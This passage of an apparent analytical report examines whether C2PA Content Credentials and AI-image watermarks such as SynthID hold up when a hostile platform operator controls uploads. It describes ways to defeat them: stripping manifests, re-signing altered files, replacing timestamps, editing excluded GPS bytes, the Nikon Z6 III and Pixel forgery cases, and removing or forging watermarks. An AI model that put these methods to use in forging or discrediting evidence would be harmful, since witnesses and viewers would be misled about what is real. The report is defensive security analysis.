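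The Board's criticism that Meta used C2PA inconsistently links to Indicator's first audit and seems to rest on it, so it isn't separate evidence. The Board's account of the Haifa post is more useful because it draws on Meta's answers to the Board's questions and shows how a platform can leave a fake unlabelled without anyone there deciding to protect it.

### Why platforms discard the record

Compression is the most innocent reason platforms lose provenance data. If the software copied the old manifest into a compressed version, the hard binding would fail, and authentic footage would look as if someone had tampered with it. To keep the record usable, the platform must sign every version, as IPTC advises publishers to do when they resize pictures for different screens. Whether the metadata survives also depends on settings. According to IPTC, most content delivery networks, which store copies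 of files close to users, can keep it if configured to.

Privacy is a more serious reason. Photos often contain the coordinates of where someone took them, and few people want to publish their home address. Signed records raise the same problem. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her production software supports C2PA, and it asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A platform that preserved every record might expose someone like her. But this doesn't justify deleting everything, because the C2PA standard allows a later signer to redact some statements in an earlier record. A platform could remove a name and keep the note that an AI tool made the file.

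The third reason is cost, since signing billions of files takes computing power and engineers' time to produce a record that few users will open. TikTok's signed downloads suggest that a large platform can afford it. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that the company has labelled more than 3 billion videos by various methods and joined C2PA's steering committee in July. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA and need only the will. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which posts with AI labels attracted less engagement, so platforms that sell advertising may have little reason to hurry.

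A platform can still use the record before discarding it. When a file arrives, the server can open the manifest, check the signature and find the statement that an AI tool made the content. It stores that result in its own database, alongside the post's caption and like count. Compression software then turns the pixels and sound into new files without the manifest. When someone views the post, the app reads the stored result and displays the label.

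The label is therefore a record in the operator's database, and the operator can change it without altering the video. It also doesn't carry over when someone saves the video and posts it elsewhere. Some platforms don't display it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the provenance data but sometimes used it only internally. The operator of such a platform can know that a video is synthetic without telling users.

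### Truth Social and Telegram

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Truth Social or Telegram. For Truth Social, the best evidence is the SynthID watermark that fact-checkers could read in pictures from Trump's account. That evidence doesn't show whether manifests survive there or whether the platform would label an ordinary user's AI image.

Telegram compresses a picture sent as a photo and strips its Exif data, but delivers a picture sent as a file unchanged, according to *How Photo Metadata Survives in WhatsApp, Telegram, and Signal*, a guide from the file-sharing company Fast.io. If that is right, a manifest inside the file should also survive with its hard binding intact, because the bytes are the same. Anyone could check this by comparing hashes of the file before sending and after receipt.

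Such metadata has been useful in at least one case. WITNESS's *How To Batch Export Videos from Telegram* (2023) describes how Russian sources tried to justify the invasion with videos that they claimed showed Ukrainian soldiers on Russian soil. Metadata from the Telegram videos showed that the people filming were in eastern Ukraine. The metadata was unsigned and anyone could have edited it, but the people making the false claim apparently had not.

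### What a hostile operator gains from the ordinary losses

Most of the platforms in these tests had promised to label AI content, and several help run the coalition that writes the standard. A hostile operator has no reason to preserve more provenance data than they did, and its stripping would look the same as theirs. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence against a witness's clip of soldiers firing on a crowd. Even if the witness's phone had signed the clip, ordinary compression would probably have destroyed the signature without any order from the operator.

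Whether the fake video of the politician taking a bribe keeps its provenance data depends on the tool that made it. If the owner used Gemini, a SynthID watermark would probably survive ordinary processing, and the operator would have to remove it deliberately. A video from Adobe's generator or OpenAI's developer tools would lose its only machine-readable evidence during upload. The upload test doesn't show how well a watermark would survive an operator's attempt to destroy it.

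A missing label on one of the owner's posts also means little by itself. Excluding Luma's unmarked files, the four platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, so they missed about one marked file in three. Even a run of unlabelled fakes may not be suspicious, because misses depend on the tool that made the file. X labelled both of OpenAI's files and neither of Adobe's, so an owner who always used Adobe's generator could post unlabelled fakes for years without any special treatment. If misses were independent instead, five unlabelled fakes in a row would look suspicious, because that would happen only about once in 200 times.

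For a fair test, someone could make a picture with the same generator the owner used, post it from several ordinary accounts, and see whether it gets the label that the owner's post lacks. The comparison works best when the owner's post still has a readable watermark.

X may soon make its labels easier to check. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, describes designs that would tell users why X flagged a post and how its maker used AI. If a label cited a manifest, a photographer with the original file could show that the file had never contained one. A vague reason, such as a detector's overall result, would give the photographer no specific claim to disprove.

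All the upload tests used AI-generated files, so they measured how often platforms miss fakes but not how often they label real footage as AI-generated. If an operator calls a false label an honest mistake, outsiders have no normal error rate to compare it with.

Meta has just made such a mistake more harmful. On 2 December it announced that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content, and accounts that keep posting it will no longer be recommended to new people (Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Meta concedes that its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators ask for a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Creators can also regain their reach by declaring that they used AI. The rule is sensible against spam, but on a hostile platform the operator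 would also run the review, and a witness whose genuine clip had been flagged might find that the only way to get it seen was to say, falsely, that AI had made it.

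## What do C2PA Content Credentials still prove on a hostile platform?

Most platforms discard Content Credentials at upload, but viewers still come across files that have them. TikTok signs downloads of posts it has labelled, and the person who took a picture may send the original to a reporter. A hostile operator could also let through a credential that suits it. Anyone with a validator can check such a file, but what the result proves depends on which checks the operator could have influenced.

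### How a validator checks a file

Suppose the witness's phone signed the clip of the soldiers, and a reporter opens the original file in a validator. The software works in roughly the order set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification:

1. It looks for manifests in the file. If several programs have handled the file there may be several, and the validator starts with the newest.
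2. It checks the signature on the claim against the public key in the signer's certificate. If anyone has changed the claim since the phone signed it, this check fails.
3. It finds out who vouches for the certificate. A certificate authority signed it, a larger authority may have signed that authority's own certificate, and the validator follows the chain until it reaches a name on its trust list or runs out of links.
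4. It checks the timestamp, if there is one. A timestamp is a signed statement from a separate time service that the signature already existed at a given moment. The validator may also ask whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, which means cancelling it early, usually because somebody has misused the key.
5. It reads the assertions and confirms that each one matches a hash in the claim. It does the same for the records of any ingredients.
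6. It computes a new hash of the file's protected bytes and compares that with the hard binding.

*c2pa 0.80.0*, the Docs.rs documentation for an open-source C2PA library, lists three validation results. A manifest is "Invalid" if it fails validation, "Valid" if it passes the cryptographic checks, and "Trusted" if its certificate also traces back to an authority on the trust list.

For the witness's clip, "Trusted" would mean that a key the phone's maker vouches for signed these exact bytes, no later than the time on the timestamp. It wouldn't show what the soldiers were doing, which country they were in, or whether the caption is accurate, since the operator can write any caption it likes. At an event recapped in Content Authenticity Initiative's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and the Battle for Digital Trust*, the researcher Renée DiResta similarly called credentials valuable but said they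 don't solve the problem of content taken out of context.

### Removing the credential

A hostile operator can strip the manifest, as ordinary compression does by default. The validator then finds nothing and can't distinguish the clip from one that was never signed. A copy of the manifest may survive in a manifest store, but finding it requires a watermark or fingerprint match, and the operator could have damaged those too.

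Viewers then have to decide whether a missing credential counts against a file. By Bayes' rule, it does so only if fakes lack credentials more often than genuine files do:

odds that the file is genuine, after seeing no credential = odds before × (share of genuine files without one ÷ share of fakes without one)

In a hypothetical set of 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes, cameras signed 60 of the genuine clips, and forgers tricked a camera into signing one of the fakes. These numbers favor C2PA, because few cameras sign anything today.

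| What the platform does with credentials | Genuine clips without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a clip without one is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| Strips 99 out of 100 | 99.4 | 99.99 | 49.9% |
| Strips them all | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If a platform keeps every credential, a missing one lowers the chance that a clip is genuine from 50 to 29 per cent. The viewer learns nothing from a missing credential if the platform strips them all. Low adoption has nearly the same effect as stripping. If cameras had signed only 5 of the 100 genuine clips, a clip without a credential would have about a 49 per cent chance of being genuine, even on the platform that keeps every credential.

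The calculation assumes that the platform treats all files alike, but an operator could strip only the witness's credentials and keep most other people's. Viewers who knew the platform's good record would then estimate only a 29 per cent chance that the witness's clip was real, even though it was. Selective stripping therefore does more damage on a platform with a reputation for preserving evidence, and the damage grows as more cameras sign their files. A commentary from Poynter, the journalism institute, argues that the industry should label what is real instead of trying to label AI. That could work well where platforms cooperate, but it would also give a hostile operator more to gain from deleting a label.

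### Changing the file and signing it again

If the operator leaves the manifest in place but alters the picture, such as by painting out the soldiers' insignia, the picture's hash no longer matches the hard binding and the validator reports the mismatch. This part of the standard holds up best against a powerful adversary, because the operator can't update the hash and re-sign the manifest without the phone's private key.

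The operator can instead replace the phone's record with one signed under its own key. The cryptographic checks then succeed because the new signature and hash match the altered file, and nothing in the file refers to the phone. If the operator's certificate doesn't chain to the trust list, the result is "Valid" instead of "Trusted", a difference few viewers will notice. Microsoft researcher Paquin (2025) compares this kind of forgery to a lookalike web address, which misleads people who don't look closely.

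An operator may also already be an accepted signer. TikTok and xAI appear to be, since a public validator accepts their credentials. The trust list is meant to establish who a signer is, and C2PA leaves viewers to decide whether to believe that signer. So an operator on the list could sign a false statement that AI made the witness's clip and still get the best result a validator can give.

Signing a false credential would be risky for the operator, because the signature would identify it. If the witness's original file surfaced with the phone's signature intact, anyone could compare the two records. C2PA would then have to decide whether to drop the operator from the trust list, which would be awkward if the operator sat on C2PA's steering committee, as TikTok, Meta and Google do.

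The owner who made the bribe video can do something safer. The commercial generator signs the video with a manifest that labels it as AI-generated. The owner deletes that manifest, opens the video in an ordinary editing program that supports C2PA, and saves it. The program signs a new record showing that it opened an existing file and saved a copy. This record is accurate but doesn't include the video's AI origin. C2PA allows incomplete histories and bases trust on the most recent signer, which makes sense when a newspaper crops an old photo. A careful reader would notice that the history begins with a file of unknown origin, but most people would probably just notice a well-known software company's name and a tick.

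### True records that mislead

In the trivial-edit trick, an AI tool truthfully signs a barely changed photo as AI-edited. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, meaning one that makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

A hostile operator could run a photo from the witness through another company's AI editing tool, asking only for a slightly smoother patch of sky, and post the result. The operator's app would read the Content Credentials the tool attached and show users a notice that AI was involved. If users complained, the operator could point to a signed statement from a reputable company with no stake in the matter.

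The full record would correct this impression because it shows that the tool opened an existing file. The error comes from reducing the record to a two-word label. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that verification sites show where in the picture the edits are, with thumbnails of the earlier version if possible. This is a sensible remedy for careless platforms, but a hostile operator would ignore it, and the thumbnail is only as reliable as the file the operator gave the tool.

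The original photo defeats the attack, because anyone who puts it next to the operator's version can see that the soldiers are identical and only the sky differs. This comparison is persuasive even if the witness has no credential, although a signed original makes it harder for the operator to claim that it is fake.

Young and colleagues also recommend showing the public only "high-confidence" results. In their view, a conventional offline device such as an ordinary camera can't provide these, because its owner may be able to interfere with the signing. They want cameras to sign inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the device's hardware. By that standard, even some of C2PA's founders would treat many signed photographs as weak evidence.

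### The Nikon Z6 III

In early September 2025, Adam Horshack got his Nikon Z6 III, which had C2PA signing switched on, to sign a picture that came mostly from another camera. He exploited the multiple-exposure mode, which combined signed and unsigned photos into one authenticated file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the signing service on 5 September. Horshack then had the camera sign an entirely AI-made picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, and a validator accepted it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

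Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirms that Nikon told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* covered the notice together with Horshack's method for the pug picture, which suggests that the notice went out in September. Golaszewski and colleagues give November 2025 for the revocation itself, but their summary, dated 23 April 2026, also describes a check made "over six months later", which would put the revocation in October at the latest. Nikon may have announced the revocation in September and taken some weeks to carry it out, or one of the two figures may be wrong.

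Revocation works only if validators check for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites went on accepting the falsified pictures. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, a post on a software vendor's blog, explains that common validators skip the revocation check unless the user turns it on, and that the Nikon forgeries correctly fail when the check is on. Months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues opened Horshack's AI picture in two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's Inspect tool reported a valid signature and Verifieddit an invalid one, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

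Nikon seems to have acted quickly and responsibly, and its signing service was still down in early 2026, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*. A hostile operator needs only one such camera. With it, the owner could have signed the bribe video's best frame as a Nikon photograph, and at least one major checking tool would still have accepted it months after Nikon's response.

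The problem extends beyond Nikon. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-made picture with a valid credential from Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines.

### The security analysis of April 2026

Horshack had found a fault in one company's camera, while Golaszewski and colleagues asked whether the standard itself was sound. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme, under which C2PA certifies products. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols, building a mathematical model of the messages and searching it for ways an attacker could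 cheat.

Golaszewski and colleagues interpret the C2PA standard as claiming that validators should detect both tampering with the credential and changes to the protected bytes of the file. They think any such system needs to meet three more goals. The camera and validator should agree on the time of signing, validators should agree with each other, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable. They conclude that the standard meets none of these five goals.

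The revocation gap affects all of them, because someone with a compromised key can sign anything. C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, since the method it allows has the validator ask an outside server about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues respond that the specification forbids a more private method, in which the validator downloads a list of all revoked certificates and checks that instead. This seems a good response, and web browsers have long faced the same choice.

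Anyone can replace the timestamp on a Content Credential, and validators will show the new date without a warning. This is possible because the phone signs the claim before the time service signs a statement about the phone's signature, so nothing the phone signed refers to the timestamp. An honest time service only certifies the current time, so an attacker could normally make a file look newer but not older. Even that would help a hostile operator. If the witness filmed the shooting on the 3rd and the operator replaced the timestamp on the 20th, the record would leave open the possibility that the clip was made at any time between those dates, which is long enough for someone to have made a fake.

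The specification allows an "exclusion range", a stretch of bytes that the hash does not protect, so that people can later delete private details such as their location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS coordinates there. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in a signed Pixel picture, and ProofMode's conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. An operator could use this to make a picture of a massacre appear to come from another country while leaving the phone's signature intact. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that the device sign such details separately, so that a user can delete them but nobody can rewrite them undetected.

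Credentials can also expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A good timestamp is meant to prevent this failure by showing that the file was signed before the certificate expired. But the timestamp is optional, and if an operator removed it, the credential would fail validation once the certificate expired.

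Because validators disagree, an operator can also choose one that gives the result it wants and post a screenshot. Golaszewski and colleagues found conforming validators that contradicted each other about the same file, and they describe certification as largely self-reported, with no examination of a product's source code. Their finding contradicts *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, in which the Content Authenticity Initiative, a supporter of the standard, says that the conformance programme ensures that implementations "behave consistently and predictably".

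The finding that C2PA fails all five goals is less serious for most people than it sounds. An operator without a compromised key still can't change the bytes protected by someone else's signature without invalidating it, and the analysis found nothing wrong with the cryptography. But a hostile platform has money, engineers and time, and it needs only one compromised camera to give fakes valid credentials. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, which is reasonable if "relying" means treating a valid credential as sufficient proof.

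The repairs so far are partial. Golaszewski and colleagues say the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but they don't specify which in their summary. C2PA's announcement of version 2.3 covers live video, new file types, clearer editing histories and links to cloud sources. Young and colleagues add that the conformance programme now enforces security levels for signing certificates, so a validator could show that one signature came from better-protected hardware than another. Version 2.4 followed in April and, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, addressed none of their concerns. It seems to be the latest version, and C2PA doesn't appear to have published a reply to their analysis.

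### Promises and honest publishers

In June 2025 the American research institute RAND published a commentary on the gap between promise and performance, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. *Digital Provenance*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites it as a warning against overpromising what these systems can deliver for security. Such promises are easy to find. Apple advertises that the iPhone 18 Pro's new signing feature lets people "prove the authenticity of an image". In Fortune (2025) the New York politician Alex Bores compared C2PA with HTTPS, the certificate system that made online banking safe, and said that basically the same technique "works for images, video, and for audio".

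When someone visits a bank's website, a browser that the bank didn't write checks the site's HTTPS certificate. Nearly every serious site has a certificate, so the browser can warn people when one is missing. On a social platform, the operator writes the app that would check Content Credentials, and most files have none, so a warning would appear on almost everything. HTTPS also doesn't verify that a website is honest, so a fake video on X still reaches the viewer over a secure connection.

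Defenders of the standard reasonably reply that they never meant it to catch liars. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), written with its British counterpart, presents provenance as a way for an organisation to keep a verifiable record of what it has put online. The NSA and allied agencies recommended Content Credentials in January 2025 on similar grounds, and advised adding a watermark and a fingerprint so that a lost credential can be found again. An NSA employee later co-wrote the critical analysis, but that doesn't mean the agency changed its mind. Ibrahim (2026) makes a more ambitious case in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*. Ibrahim, an executive at Truepic, which sells authentication technology, concedes that it is no silver bullet but says that signing at capture verifies where an image came from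 and whether anyone has altered it. "Verifies" is too strong a word given the Nikon and Pixel forgeries.

Content Credentials still work fairly well on a hostile platform for the narrower purpose of showing what a publisher signed. A ministry or newspaper that signs its pictures keeps the signed copies and can publish them on its own website, so it can produce the original if the platform's operator passes off a doctored version. Many newsrooms may not manage this, since journalists at an event described in Tech Policy Press said that C2PA is hard to implement. It also protects only people who want others to know where their material came from. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* noted in 2024 that the standard seemed to suit well-intentioned actors and that its strength against adversaries was unclear, which is still a fair description.

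RAND's warning and the defenders' case are compatible. Content Credentials let honest publishers identify their own work, and problems arise when someone promotes the credentials as a way to identify everyone else's fakes.

### The bribe video and the witness's clip

Content Credentials do almost nothing against the owner's video of the politician taking a bribe. The generator's signed statement that AI made the video exists only in the copy the owner received and perhaps in the generator company's manifest store. The owner can delete the statement from the copy before posting it. If the owner forgets, the platform's software will probably remove it anyway, and the owner can make sure that it does. The politician has no original to produce, because the event never happened.

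The witness is better off if the phone signed the clip and the witness still has the file. The witness can then validate the file outside the platform, where the operator can't change the result. To keep claiming that the clip is AI-made, the operator would have to argue that the witness filmed a screen or tampered with the phone. Both are possible, as Nikon cameras and Pixel phones have shown, but they are specific accusations that an expert can investigate, unlike a bare "AI-generated" label.

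More witnesses may soon have signed photos. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) welcomes an iPhone 18 Pro feature that signs photo data at the moment of capture. Gregory and colleagues at WITNESS, with the Guardian Project, began building their own signing tools about fifteen years ago, long before anyone could generate a convincing video, because people kept claiming that real footage from places like Syria was false. Apple describes its feature as being for photos, so it may not help witnesses who film.

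Signing a file can also expose the witness. The operator receives the manifest at upload and can read it before deleting it. Depending on the software, the manifest may identify the device, the place and even the person, as in the scenario Masnick retells about the filmmaker whose program had her name. So the platform's users may see no credential while the operator has learned who filmed the soldiers. A witness who distrusts the operator loses little by removing the manifest before posting, since it would probably not have reached viewers anyway, and can give the signed original to a reporter.

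## Do watermarks survive an operator who wants them gone?

The owner can delete the signed record on the bribe video in seconds because the file stores it separately from the picture. A watermark is part of the picture, so removing it requires changing the pixels. Ordinary platforms seldom remove watermarks by accident, and in the September 2026 upload test, SynthID watermarks outlasted nearly all the metadata. A hostile operator can try much harder to remove them, and it may also want to add an AI watermark to real footage.

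### Putting a watermark in and reading it back

Google's SynthID is the mark that fact-checkers found in the De Niro picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind built it. The system has two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture but leaves it looking the same. The decoder gives any picture a score, which should be high if the mark is there. Google trains both on pictures that it has compressed, cropped, rotated or otherwise altered, so that the decoder learns to find the mark despite such changes.

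To keep the mark invisible, the developers limit how much the encoder may change a picture. They tested this by trying to pick the marked version from a side-by-side pair, and wanted their success rate to be little better than chance. A mark is easier to destroy if it is fainter or carries more information. This information, called the payload, is a string of bits that can identify the generator or point to a record. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

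Some other schemes add the watermark during generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and gradually refining it. Several schemes hide a pattern in that starting noise, and the decoder works backwards from the finished picture to look for it. Google preferred to add its mark afterwards, partly because one encoder can then serve every generator the company runs. A mark added afterwards is also easier to turn on or off, which would help a hostile operator with its own generator as much as it helps Google.

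### Where to set the threshold

A watermark decoder reports a mark only when its score reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold at 0.75 for Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. The mark was a known string of 256 bits, and the score was the share of bits that the decoder read correctly. A perfect reading scores 1, and an unmarked picture should score about 0.5, because a random guess at a bit is right half the time. The threshold was halfway between the two, so at least 192 of the 256 bits had to match.

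Suppose that each bit the decoder reads from an unmarked picture is an independent, fair coin flip. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, then limits how often luck alone can reach the threshold:

chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−256 × 0.131) ≈ 3 in 10¹⁵

The 0.131 measures how far 75 per cent agreement is from the 50 per cent expected by chance, and is calculated as 0.75 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.5). At that rate, a service checking a billion genuine pictures a day would expect about one false alarm in a thousand years.

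The bound assumes that the bits are independent, and they may not be. The decoder is a neural network processing a real picture, and a feature such as a striped wall could push many bits the same way at once. If the bits moved in blocks of eight, there would be only 32 coin flips instead of 256, and the bound would rise to exp(−32 × 0.131), or about 1.5 per cent, even though the mark would still have 256 bits and a threshold of 0.75.

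Nemecek and colleagues' 500 unmarked pictures scored 0.502 on average, and the lowest scored 0.410, which is about what fair coins would give. None raised a false alarm, but a sample of 500 shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. Gowal and colleagues say that the bits usually can't be treated as fair coins and that very low false-alarm rates simulated on such assumptions have proved misleading. Google instead compares a picture's score with the scores of many pictures known to be unmarked, and its method lets the decoder return no answer when the score is unclear. By that method, a claim of one false alarm in a thousand needs at least 999 unmarked pictures, and a claim of 3 in 10¹⁵ would need more than 300 trillion.

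High error rates occur in practice. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available watermarks and found that the detector supplied with the well-known TrustMark watermark detected a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They recommend that verifiers check for the specific payload they expect, rather than for any mark. They also found that the same watermark could yield different bits on two common types of processor because they convert colours differently.

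For a witness with a genuine picture, the false-alarm rate matters most. A platform that scanned ten million genuine pictures a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag ten thousand of them, enough for the operator to hide one deliberate false accusation among them.

### Ordinary processing

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 30 everyday changes, including compression, crops, flips, photo filters and overlaid text. They marked 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet research collection and set the detection threshold to allow 0.1 per cent false alarms. The decoder found the mark in 99.98 per cent of the pictures when the strength of each change varied at random, and in 99.72 per cent when each change was at its harshest setting. The best rival mark scored 90.62 and 83.37 per cent in the same two tests.

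Google ran this test on its own product and used still pictures, so it is weaker evidence about the bribe video. The result for pictures does fit what outsiders have seen on real platforms. The payload is more fragile than the mark. After the harshest combinations of changes, the decoder read about 89 per cent of the bits correctly and got roughly 14 of the 136 wrong. A detector can therefore still find the SynthID mark in a damaged picture after the number inside has become unreadable, unless the payload includes enough redundancy to repair it.

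### Deliberate removal

Surviving Instagram's compression is much easier for a watermark than surviving an engineer's attempt to remove it. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and say they focused on making attacks difficult and expensive.

In a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed a variety of watermarks while preserving image quality. Zhao and colleagues had already proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, according to a summary by Nemecek and colleagues. Neither result settled how well a commercial watermark would survive.

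*MarkNull* (August 2026) reports attacks on the SynthID watermark in 20 images from Google's Imagen 3, with Gemini judging whether the mark remained. The mark withstood a simple attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty images are too few for a reliable success rate, but a platform's operator needs to succeed with only one video.

Other designs have done better in their developers' own tests. *PP-Mark* (2026) describes an attack that pushed the detection score below the threshold, but only by ruining the picture. That is a fair result against one kind of attack, but a cleverer attack might still work. Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as nation states, to be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. A large platform has enough engineers to count as an advanced attacker too.

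Sometimes a mark disappears without anybody attacking it. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, used ordinary AI editors to make the sort of changes users ask for, such as a new background or a different style. They tested eight research watermarks and five editors, with thresholds set for about 1 per cent false alarms, and then put the edited pictures through seven further changes, including compression and blurring, one at a time. The ranges below run across the five editors:

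| Watermark | Still detected after an AI edit | After the edit and one further change (average of seven) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG, T2S and GS | 100% | 99–100% |

Most of these marks survive a single edit. When Lee and Cho made five edits in a row with one editor, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98 to 6 per cent. Five other marks stayed at 100 per cent, but the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures had narrowed for four of them, so those marks had weakened too. SynthID was not among the eight marks tested. An operator that offers AI editing or "enhancement" in its own app could weaken some marks this way and have an innocent explanation.

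### Forgery

An operator who wants to call the witness's clip AI-made would benefit if it had an AI watermark. Removing a watermark means lowering a picture's detection score below the threshold, and forging one means raising the score above it. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between defending against removal and defending against forgery. Lowering the threshold to catch damaged marks makes forgery easier.

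Some watermarks are easy to forge. *CHORD* (2026) compares two watermarks for the same kind of image generator, under an attacker who has collected 500 marked pictures, which a platform that hosts AI pictures could easily do. With the older design, ClusterMark, 96.3 per cent of the forged pictures passed the decoder's test, and their scores were close to those of genuinely marked pictures. With the newer one, only 2.0 per cent passed, but that design is the paper's own, so others should repeat the test.

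*Reject and Report* (2026) comes closest to the witness's situation. In one example, the researchers transferred a generator's watermark to a real photograph from an American military image library. The paper proposes a watermark designed to make such forgeries evident. Until companies adopt something similar, a positive result means that the picture contains the watermark, but it doesn't quite prove that the generator made the picture.

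The operator may not need to forge anything, because a trivial edit in a commercial tool can also leave that tool's genuine watermark in the witness's footage. Unlike a signed record, a watermark alone usually doesn't show that the tool had opened an existing file.

An operator with its own encoder has even less work to do, because nothing in the technique restricts watermarking to AI output. In Google's robustness test, the encoder successfully marked ImageNet photographs. A SynthID mark indicates AI because Google chooses to apply it only to AI output, but a company willing to lie could put its own mark on anything.

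There are two partial defences against copying a watermark from one picture to another. Google trains SynthID so that a transplanted mark should not work. Young and colleagues point out that even if it does, its payload still identifies the picture it came from, so a verifier who looks up that record will find a different picture. This requires a decoder that reveals the payload and a company that lets outsiders consult its records, but a reporter who asks Gemini about a picture normally gets only an answer about the mark.

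### Who should be able to run the decoder?

Outsiders need a decoder to check an operator's claims about a watermark, but anyone who can run the decoder can eventually use its outputs to work out how to remove or forge the mark. Security researchers call this an oracle attack.

The Secure Digital Music Initiative, an attempt around 2000 to protect songs with watermarks, opened a detector to the public as a challenge. Researchers repeatedly beat the detector without seeing how it worked, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes. *Position* also argues that public detectors let independent researchers test a mark consistently without depending on a company's portal, but it concludes that systems meant for security should avoid relying on a public detector.

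In principle, a watermark could work like a digital signature, which everyone can check but only one party can make. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) requires that anyone with the public key can detect such a watermark, that it survives a defined set of changes, and that nobody without the private key can produce an accepted picture, except by altering a marked one. The proposed construction computes a compact description of the picture, signs it, and hides both the description and the signature in the pixels. A checker verifies the signature and confirms that the description still fits the picture. The paper shows that such a scheme can exist, but building it would require a description that stays stable under every ordinary change and cannot be fooled, and a watermark that can reliably hold both the description and the signature. Current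 methods fall short of these requirements.

*PP-Mark* is a more practical attempt at public checking. In its forgery test, only about 1 per cent of attempts passed, and the pictures were badly degraded. However, the check uses some binding metadata as well as the picture, so a viewer would have to get that metadata from a source the operator doesn't control.

Most companies compromise. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its decoder to the public. A company can also limit what its decoder reveals. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) studied watermarks in AI-written text and found that an attacker who sees only "watermarked" or "not watermarked" does slightly better than one who sees nothing. Such an attacker learns when to stop but not what to change. The paper also found signs that misuse of a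 detector's feedback can be detected. These findings may not carry over to pictures.

The argument for a public yes-or-no watermark detection service seems stronger when the platform is hostile. The operator is a large company that may well get a decoder as a partner even if the public can't. Secrecy would then mostly keep out witnesses, politicians and local reporters. Google already lets anyone ask Gemini to check for SynthID, and *MarkNull* used that service to discover SynthID's weakness, which is both a drawback and a benefit of openness. The service also has to be reliable, and Gemini gave inconsistent answers about SynthID on the altered photo of the protester Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest.

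### Generators that add no mark

All of this assumes the fake was watermarked in the first place, and one made with an open-source model may not have been. Some open models do add a watermark, but the user can turn it off. Nemecek and colleagues disabled the one built into Stable Diffusion XL because they needed unmarked images for their experiment. A platform operator with a decent computer can do the same.

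An operator that owns a commercial generator can also get unmarked pictures from inside the company. Google decides what to mark, and Gowal and colleagues mention leaving out some content, such as nearly uniform images, where an invisible mark is hard to achieve. That is a sensible engineering choice, but a hostile company could add an exception for its owner's account, and it would look like any other line in the settings. Outsiders could confirm that pictures made with an ordinary account have marks, but that wouldn't show whether the owner's pictures do. In the September test, the researchers found no watermark they could read in Grok's files, so an unmarked Grok picture from Musk would not stand out.

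### Finding a lost record through the watermark

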